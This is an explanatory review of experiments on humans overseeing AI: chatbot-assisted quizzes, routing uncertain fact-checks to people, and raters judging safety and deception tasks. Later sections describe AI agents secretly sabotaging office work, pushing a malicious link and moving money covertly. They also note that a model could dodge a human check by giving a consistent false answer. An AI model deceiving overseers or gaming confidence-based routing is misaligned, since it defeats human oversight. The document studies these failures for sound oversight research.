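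On MMLU, participants said they asked for definitions and single facts before asking the whole question, or presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between options. On QuALITY, they said they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, obtained the transcripts and found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and people who had reset the conversation were also less likely to be right.

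*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, gives figures for a replication with a stronger model. The difference on MMLU was larger in the replication, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no significant difference in either experiment.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain on MMLU may have come from people answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never spots a flaw in the model's output.

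Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 60. The person alone scores 55%. A model that is right on 60% of both kinds of question scores 60%. If the person answers the 40 and defers to the model on the rest, the final accuracy is 40 + 36 = 76%. The table shows what happens as the model gets more of the 40 right while its accuracy on the other 60 stays the same.

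| Model right on the 40 the person knows | Model right on the other 60 | Model alone | Person answers 40 and defers on 60 | Gain over deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36 | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| 36 | 36 | 72% | 76% | 4 points |
| 40 | 36 | 76% | 76% | 0 points |

In general, if k is the share of questions the person knows and a is the model's accuracy on those questions, the gain over always deferring is k(1 − a). The model's accuracy on the remaining questions affects the final accuracy but not the gain. In the last row, the model still gets 24 questions wrong, and the person catches none of them. This is the nested case described earlier, and it arises here without any intent to deceive.

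The strategy also requires people to know which questions they can answer correctly. If the person in the example is wrongly certain about five of the other 60 questions, the strategy scores 73% instead of 76%. That is still better than the model in the first two rows, but worse than the model in the third. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of overconfidence when people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Experienced tutors often overrode correct AI suggestions, while people with no tutoring experience followed the AI more consistently and became more accurate as a result. People with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

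The strategy fits the 2022 accuracies well. Someone who knew 43% of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, as the unaided participants did. Deferring to a model that is right 57% of the time, instead of guessing, would raise this to 76%, close to the observed 75.4%. But the match depends on the baseline, because the same calculation gives 80% with the model's accuracy when it reasoned first.

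The message counts are weaker evidence than they may appear. People probably send more messages on hard questions and still get more of them wrong, so the same pattern could occur even if every extra message helped. Right answers also took more than four messages on average, which is a lot for someone who simply accepts what the model says. The tests covered about 400 conversations, but these came from four people. The reanalysis shows that the 2022 result could have occurred without skilled cross-examination, though some may still have taken place.

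The strategy doesn't explain the QuALITY results well, because participants had no time to read the story and could hardly have known the answers. If errors were independent, an oracle that picked the right answer whenever either the unaided person or the model had it would score 79%, or 83% if the model reasoned first. Participants with the model scored 77% individually and 86% when their answers were combined by vote. Real people can't choose as well as an oracle, so they probably used the model to find the relevant passages and then worked out some answers that neither they nor the model would have reached alone.

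*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) gave people a source document and an assistant that retrieves passages from it. They were more accurate than the assistant alone with every model in the study. However, they used only the assistant for 66% of questions and both the assistant and the document for 25%, so checking the source may explain only part of the gain.

### Questions that participants knew little about

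Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people to see whether talking with a chatbot helps when people know little about the subject themselves. Each person answered four two-option questions, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants received tips based on the techniques people had found useful in 2022.

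Half of them also read two short arguments by the model, one for each option, before the conversation. Considering both sides was meant to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% |
| People with the model and arguments for both options | 73% |

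People who only talked to the model did significantly worse than the model alone. People who saw both arguments did slightly worse than the model, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants in both groups would have done at least as well by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

Recchia and colleagues found that participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have corrected the model on about 9% of all questions and ended up wrong on about another 13%, where its direct answer had been right. In 40 of the 72 successes, participants had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or combined facts from several of them. In another 20, the model's replies supported the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model that was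 consistently wrong, or one that could defend a false answer without contradicting itself.

Participants who read the two-sided arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This comparison was exploratory, though, and the improvement in overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Accuracy lost in the conversation

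A conversation can also make the model less accurate before the person has judged anything. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had 650 people answer MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also measured each model's accuracy without a person, both when it had to reply with a single letter and when it could write a normal response. The table averages the five subjects and covers participants who could use the AI straight away.

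| | People alone | Model alone, single letter | Model alone, free text | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 69% | 85% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 38% | 61% | 67% |

People using GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone when the model could answer only with a letter, but 10 points less accurate when it could write freely. Free text is the fairer comparison, because the model could also write freely when talking to participants. The 2022 experiment has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the assisted participants' lead over the model on MMLU shrinks from 18 points to 10 when the model can reason before answering.

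With Llama, people and model together were more accurate than either alone, but mainly because they were good at different subjects. People were right on 79% of the moral questions and Llama on 49%, while Llama was better at the other four subjects, though barely at college mathematics. Taking the answers in each subject from whichever was better at it would also have scored 67%.

Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people reached a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In most of them, the participant did not give GPT-4o the question in close to its original form. Many participants asked a related but different question or left out information needed to solve the problem. The interface blocked copying and pasting, which probably made these changes more common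 than they would be in ordinary use.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed these data and reached a more favourable conclusion. It estimated that people gained 16 points from working with Llama and 24 from working with GPT-4o, and found gains even on questions the AI could not solve alone. But the accuracies it gives for the models alone, 39% and 71%, are close to the single-letter scores. A model that fails when it can give only a letter may succeed when it writes out its working, so some of the apparent benefit of collaboration may be the model's own ability.

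Their finding about differences between people depends less on the baseline. Unaided accuracy predicted accuracy with the AI only moderately well (the two underlying abilities had a correlation of 0.34), so knowing the subject is only part of what makes someone good at getting answers from a chatbot. People whose prompts took account of what the AI knew tended to do better with it, but not when working alone.

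### Checking a written answer with web research

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside evidence. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer written by GPT-4 instead of talking to a model. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). The instructions described its answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

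Participants gave the probability of each option before reading the answer, after reading it and after about 20 minutes of web research, during which they could not use AI tools. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. For one item, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 suggested looking up the verbs, one of which means to weep and the other to cry out.

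The guidance did not help. People who received it answered 73% of questions correctly and people who did not answered 74% correctly, both about the same as accepting GPT-4's answer every time. Scores varied so little within each group that a benefit of more than about two percentage points is unlikely. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group with guidance scored 72% and the group without it scored 74%, a small but significant difference. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, whom the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer but also gave different instructions.

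Poor guidance is one likely reason. Legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and considered only 39% of the suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues had ten additional people research the questions on the web without seeing any AI answer. This group averaged 73% accuracy, the same as the participants who had GPT-4's help. If the group's errors were independent of GPT-4's, someone who always chose the correct answer when either source had it would have been right on 93% of questions. The real overlap in errors is unknown, but people who had access to both sources did no better than either source alone.

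Scores also varied much more among the ten. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped weak participants and held back strong ones, since anyone who mostly follows the model scores near 75%. Ten people are too few to establish this, especially since the researchers did not assign them to the group at random.

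### More confident in wrong answers

After reading GPT-4's answer, participants became more confident in it, as one would expect if they knew it was usually right. Their confidence rose again after the web research, even when the answer was wrong, although it rose more when the answer was right. The increase also occurred in the second wave, where participants lost money when they got a question wrong.

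This is hard to explain as sensible caution by people who know less than the model. A good reason to trust GPT-4 justifies high confidence before the research, but not a further rise in confidence in its wrong answers. If people weigh new evidence correctly, the odds they give to false answers should on average fall or stay the same.

Participants' explanations suggest what went wrong. Several had searched for anything that contradicted GPT-4 and, when they found nothing, concluded that it was right. But finding no contradiction is little reason to trust an answer if the person would not recognise one, for example in an exception to a rule of evidence. Others confirmed some of the facts GPT-4 had mentioned and became more confident in its answer, even though an argument can contain many true statements and still reach a wrong conclusion.

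Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise as confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the experiment does not separate confirmation bias from lack of expertise. A layperson who had never seen GPT-4's answer might also find the wrong option more convincing after 20 minutes of reading, because questions that GPT-4 gets wrong may mislead people too. An experimenter could test this by showing some participants the model's answer only after their research and comparing their change in confidence with that of the others.

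Participants with and without the guidance moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but those with guidance moved less when it was right. The extra questions therefore reduced people's trust in correct answers without helping them find errors.

Recchia and colleagues tested only two simple forms of help, with non-experts answering two-option questions. They did not test debates in which each side can answer the other over several turns, and they say one can conclude little from their results about how promising scalable oversight is in general. But they knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had worked better than showing human judges the answer a leading model preferred.

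The main experiment also used only one model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model would probably write better research guidance, which may not fail as GPT-4's did. But the problem with answering what one knows and deferring to the model on the rest is likely to grow, because newer models make fewer mistakes on questions that an ordinary person can answer.

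## Fact-checking Gemini's answers

People using a chatbot had to decide when to trust it, and they often decided badly. With routing, a rule based on the model's confidence determines when to trust the model. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on the practical problem of finding false statements in a chatbot's answers.

The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an answer about why some lakes are green, for example, the sentence to check might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Raters could read the whole answer but judged only that sentence. Three people with special training in fact-checking had already rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers left out any sentence that at least one of the three thought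 contained nothing to check.

### How the AI rater works

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It checked a sentence in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims. A sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C contains two: that strawberries contain the vitamin, and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs each day.
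2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant passages and quoted them word for word.
4. It explained, claim by claim, whether the quotations supported the claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The researchers ran this process 50 times on every sentence. A program discarded runs that broke the required format, leaving about 33 per sentence on average. The AI's answer was the verdict that most of the remaining runs gave, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. Since there were only two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1. For example, if 20 out of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

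This number measures how consistent the AI is, so if the AI made the same mistake in all 50 runs, its confidence would still be 1. On these sentences, however, the measure was fairly well calibrated.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people recruited through the website Prolific checked the sentences using web searches but without the AI rater's help. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and taking the majority vote raised accuracy to 80.6%. The AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, so a designer choosing one or the other for the whole task would choose the AI.

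The routing rule kept the AI's answer if the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the human vote. Final accuracy was 89.3%, higher than the AI or the humans achieved alone. The second row of the table was calculated from the overall accuracies.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |

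People were less accurate on the sentences that were difficult for the AI, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. They took over 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them than the AI. This raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. Routing these sentences to people corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced.

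The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 that the rule sent to people. Nobody checked the other 125 because the AI's confidence in its answers was above 0.62. Even if people had made no mistakes on the 280, final accuracy would have been only 93.5%. A higher threshold would send people more of these errors, but also many more sentences that the AI gets right and people get wrong. Above a threshold of about 0.74, routing was no better than using the AI alone.

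Confident errors would be more serious if a model were trying to mislead its overseers. Under this rule, it could avoid a human check by giving the same false answer in every run.

Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same 1,918 sentences. A threshold chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new sentences, so the 1.6 points may be a slight overestimate.

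### What raters should see

The AI was less accurate than people on the 280 uncertain sentences, so its help could easily have made them less accurate. To test whether it did, Jain and colleagues divided new raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The last group saw two complete fact-checks, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was not.

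The table compares each assisted group with the unaided group on the 280 sentences. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence (the selected quotations) | More accurate | No clear change |
| Reasoning or confidence, but no verdict (two groups) | More accurate | No clear change |
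| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change |

Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With search results and evidence, raters were right on 79.3% and 64.0%. Their overall accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, and about five of those six points came from sentences the AI got right.

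Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right on about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong. That is worse than guessing, and about 16 points worse than raters with no help. They clearly relied too much on the AI, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Evidence probably helped because a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who saw only the quotations had to reach their own conclusions. The AI counted as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, so some of those cases may have contained good evidence.

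Jain and colleagues say that evidence shown without reasoning or verdicts was the only form of help that worked when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but their statistics support a weaker claim. Evidence alone was the only form that significantly improved overall accuracy, but it was significantly better than only two of the other forms, the verdict with confidence and the opposing fact-checks. A verdict alone also helped when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only a verdict were somewhat less accurate than raters without help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

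The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, which doubled raters' pay for the hour if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Raters with evidence scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, raters followed wrong verdicts that came with reasoning. So the harm from showing people everything is better established than the benefit of showing them only evidence.

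In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such harm from explanations. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Two of the three groups also read an explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

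Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. People without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups), so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. Every group saw the verdict, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done with evidence alone. Participants could ask for more research when in doubt, while the Gemini raters normally had to commit to an answer.

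### Raters who improve with practice

The ten groups were too small for useful majority votes, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with 264 people. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. With these votes, the routing rule reached a final accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with the unaided votes from the first wave.

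The two-point gain may not be due entirely to the evidence. The researchers had opened this wave to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters may have had practice that raters in the first wave lacked. A further wave showed how much practice could matter, with unaided individual accuracy rising from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones. Some raters had also gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

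By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence all at once lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The table gives the results of majority votes. Figures marked "about" are derived from the final accuracies.

| Raters | Human vote on the 280 sentences | Final accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
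| First wave, unaided | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Later wave, with evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Last wave, unaided | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Last wave, with evidence | about 80% | 90.5% |
| Last wave, with the AI's full output | about 69% | 88.9% |

Unaided raters in the last wave achieved half of the two-point improvement. They did so with 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with 5.5 in the first wave, and votes based on fewer ratings tend to be less accurate. This difference also means that the 91.3% and 90.5% figures are not directly comparable.

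Human accuracy in these experiments therefore depended on how much practice the raters had, how many of them voted and what they saw on the screen. Between the waves, the accuracy of individual raters working unaided on the uncertain sentences rose by 6.8 points, slightly more than the six points that evidence had added for less practised raters. Each point gained on those sentences adds about 0.15 points to final accuracy, because they make up 14.6% of the total.

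Which help is worth giving also depends on how accurate people are without it. Less practised raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8% on the uncertain sentences, slightly better than working alone. Practised raters who saw the same information plus the AI's confidence scored 70.0%, which was clearly worse than working alone. They had more correct answers of their own to give up. Assistance that helps beginners when it is tested could therefore reduce the same people's accuracy if it is still in place a few months later.

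Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because people who were good at the task may have been more likely to come back. The rise is clearer for individual ratings than for majority votes. The paper's appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7% in the first wave and 85.8% in the last, but the main text gives 80.6% for the first. If the appendix is right, voting had already removed most of the mistakes that practice later corrected.

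### A fact-checking experiment from MIT

Three economists, two of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were more sceptical about assistance. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that once an AI handles the cases it is confident about, showing people its predictions on the remaining cases adds almost nothing.

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of true and false statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% of them are true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and measured the probability it gave each answer. They then adjusted these probabilities to match how often the statements were true.

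Testing every possible way of dividing the work between people and an AI would take far too many experiments. Agarwal and colleagues instead estimated a single function, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" when x is below, so it is right with probability

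max(x, 1 − x).

The best rule gives a statement to a person when V(x) is larger than this and leaves it to the AI otherwise.

To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The table shows V at four values of x.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right | Person right, V(x) |
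|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a statement a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The resulting rule sends a statement to a person when the AI's confidence in its own answer is below roughly two thirds, which is close to the rule for Gemini's sentences.

The method can also predict the results of untested arrangements, if we assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. For example, people who see a batch of uncertain statements and are told only that 57% of them are true would be as accurate as people who see a single statement and are told that the AI gives it a 57% probability of being true. Agarwal and colleagues tested such predictions on about 2,000 new participants.

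| Who decides | Expected from the first stage | Measured in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI only | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Routing, people do not see the AI's probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Routing, people see the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were accurate to within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people. The researchers fixed the routing rule before recruiting the second group, so this test avoids the weakness in the Gemini experiment, which used the same sentences to choose the threshold and to measure its benefit.

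People who saw the AI's probability and made every decision themselves were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. The main cause was overconfidence in their own knowledge. For example, 29% of the statements that first-stage participants rated definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by only 0.1.

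Professionals may make the opposite mistake. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes a separate experiment in which radiologists judged their own skill well but gave too little weight to the AI. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate than having no AI. This could be a problem for routing, which sends people the cases where the AI is uncertain.

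### Where the two experiments agree

Routing with human input was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, the same gain as in the first wave of the Gemini experiment, so the MIT result doesn't imply that people add little once an AI can decide cases alone. The gain from showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received shrank to only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

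Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two studies gave people different kinds of assistance. The MIT participants saw one number, which was always fairly close to 50% on the statements that went to people, so they learned little from it. The Gemini raters saw pages and quotations, which can be enough to answer a question even when the AI cannot. But for practised raters, adding evidence raised final accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.5%, about the same small gain as in the MIT experiment.

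A more sophisticated way of combining the two judgements would also have added little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical formula using both the AI's probability and the probability each assisted person reported would be 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for routing. Routing also cut the time people spent by more than half, because they no longer looked at the cases where the AI was confident.

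The two gains of 1.6 points had different sources. GPT-4o was uncertain about roughly 45% of statements, and people were only a few points more accurate than the model on those. The Gemini rater was uncertain about 15% of its sentences, and people were almost 11 points more accurate than the rater on those. One reason for the larger gap is that the Gemini figure comes from a vote among several people, while each MIT decision came from one person. The people rating Gemini's sentences also spent well over two minutes on each one in the first wave, compared with 47 seconds per statement in the first stage of the MIT experiment.

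The gain from human input is likely to shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. Alone, it was right on 86.4% of statements. The best rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. The gain is small because most of those statements were near the edge of the uncertain range, where people are barely more accurate than the AI.

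The researchers examined 20 of the statements that Sol supposedly got wrong and found that the database's label was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, which would leave people even fewer errors to correct.

The calculation also assumes that people stay as accurate as they were in 2024, when they worked alone and quickly on an unfamiliar task. The Gemini experiment suggests this assumption is too pessimistic. If practice raised human accuracy on the uncertain statements by seven points, as it did for unaided Gemini raters, the predicted gain would grow from 0.4 points to about 1.4.

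## Human raters on safety tasks

In both fact-checking experiments, sending uncertain items to people added 1.6 points. But overseers also have to read long transcripts, detect deception and decide whether a planned action is safe. Rishub Jain, first author on the Gemini experiment, led two further studies in 2026 that tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks. In the first study, the gain from sending items to people almost vanished. In the second, help from a model barely changed people's overall accuracy, but with it they corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

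### Routing across nine sources

The first study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 1,886 items from nine existing collections. Some tested specialist knowledge, comprehension of long stories, or facts that people can look up online. Three tested whether people could detect deception. For these, raters read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and said whether its behaviour was suspicious.

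GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Its most common answer counted as the model's answer. The human answer was a majority vote among raters from a pool of 420 people recruited on Prolific. The raters were unaided only in that the experimenters gave them no help. They could search the web and use other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone.

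The researchers dropped one collection from the routing tests because the model was right on 98.3% of it. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of those 952 items, and the human vote was right on 49.9%.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human vote right** | 390 (41.0%) | 85 (8.9%) |
| **Human vote wrong** | 266 (27.9%) | 211 (22.2%) |

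An oracle would have scored 77.8%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a net gain of four items over deference. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no benefit. Three of the four extra items came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions for web research and the task most like the earlier fact-checking.

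### Why confidence missed the correctable errors

The rule sent only nine of the 85 opportunity items to people. The net gain was four, so the rule must also have replaced about five of the model's right answers with wrong ones.

The model's average confidence was 0.81 when both it and the people were right, 0.77 when only the model was right, 0.65 when only the people were right, and 0.52 when both were wrong. Very low confidence mainly indicated that a question was hard for everyone, so sending such questions to people achieves little. The errors people could correct were in the middle of the confidence range, mixed with many of the 266 items that only the model got right. Even the confidence threshold that worked best on the test items themselves would have scored only 69.5%.

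On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence did not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers often measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The best of 39 confidence measures scored 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 questions, but all 39 scored about 0.5 on the 306 deception transcripts. Better calibration cannot fix this, because even a well-calibrated model may be equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

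The deception transcripts made up a fifth of the test set but contained a third of the opportunity items (28 of 85). This may not be a good reason to have people review them, because people can be right by luck on a yes-or-no question. Opportunity was highest, at 21.9%, on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does office work while secretly attempting sabotage. The model was wrong on 42.2% of these transcripts, so a rater tossing a coin would have produced an opportunity of 21.1%. The human vote was right on only 42.2% of all the SHADE-Arena transcripts, worse than a coin toss.

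The SHADE-Arena labels are also doubtful. The researchers labelled a transcript deceptive only if the agent completed its secret task, so an agent that tried and failed counted as innocent. Shi and colleagues, who used the same transcripts in the second study, found one where the label implied that the model was wrong, but the agent had sent out confidential data as the model described. Some judgements counted as confident errors in this collection may therefore have been correct.

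### Showing people two likely answers

The first study also tested assistance on the items where the model was least confident. In one condition, 46 new raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. A vote among unaided raters scored 35.2%, and assistance raised this only to 38.5%.

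| | Items | Raters alone | Raters shown two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the items the model got right, though these were the minority. The smaller improvement on the other items could be due to chance. Raters adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly selective.

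The researchers read the individual items and found that suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for example by giving readers of a long story something specific to look for. Suggestions did harm on tedious tasks, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, where a careful person could find the answer but a wrong suggestion offered a shortcut. Raters also seemed to favour the suggestion listed first, even when the second was right.

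### Dividing a question into subtasks

In the other condition, called subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and gave an answer and a confidence score for each. Raters had to answer any subtask with a score below 0.8 and could correct the model's answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it produced about nine subtasks per question and sent one in five to raters.

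The table shows majority-vote results for most of the sources. The numbers of questions are very small.

| Source | Questions | People alone | Model alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
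| Three deception sources | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

Delegation worked well for questions that need several separate facts, because raters could look up each fact the model was unsure about. People contributed little to the improvement on QuALITY, since the model sent them almost none of the subtasks and the result equalled the model's own accuracy. On GPQA, the model was sometimes confident in every step and still reached a wrong conclusion. The 50% accuracy for people on GPQA may be too high, because the right answer was always the first option and raters chose that option unusually often.

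On deception, delegation failed because the subtasks left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person.

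Scoring zero out of 17 on a yes-or-no question is much worse than guessing, so the final answers probably did not address suspicion. A person who read the whole transcript could have noticed the link. The researchers suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, or showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

### A larger set of safety tasks

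Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items from eight sources, most of them closer to the work of overseeing AI. In SafeAgentBench, raters decide whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. In Liar's Bench, they decide whether an AI's message is deceptive. CulturalBench covers customs around the world, and in Attune, raters judge which of two chatbot replies a user preferred.

Three raters answered each item in each of three conditions (unaided and with two kinds of assistance), for a total of 35,613 judgements, and the vote of the three counted as the human answer. The 416 raters again came from Prolific. The researchers mainly compared them with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

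Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Opportunity was 12.7%, risk was 15.5%, and oracle accuracy was 78.0%. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The figures are consistent. The share that the committee and Sonnet both got right is 49.8%, whether calculated as the committee's accuracy minus opportunity or as Sonnet's accuracy minus risk. Subtracting the 22.0% that both got wrong from 100% gives the oracle's 78.0%.

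In the first study, only people were right on 8.9% of items, and only the model was right on 27.9%. The two shares are much closer here, so people have more room to help. This is partly because the researchers accepted only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They also rejected several tests that models had almost solved, including one for hidden backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%. The 12.7% therefore applies to tasks chosen for being hard for models.

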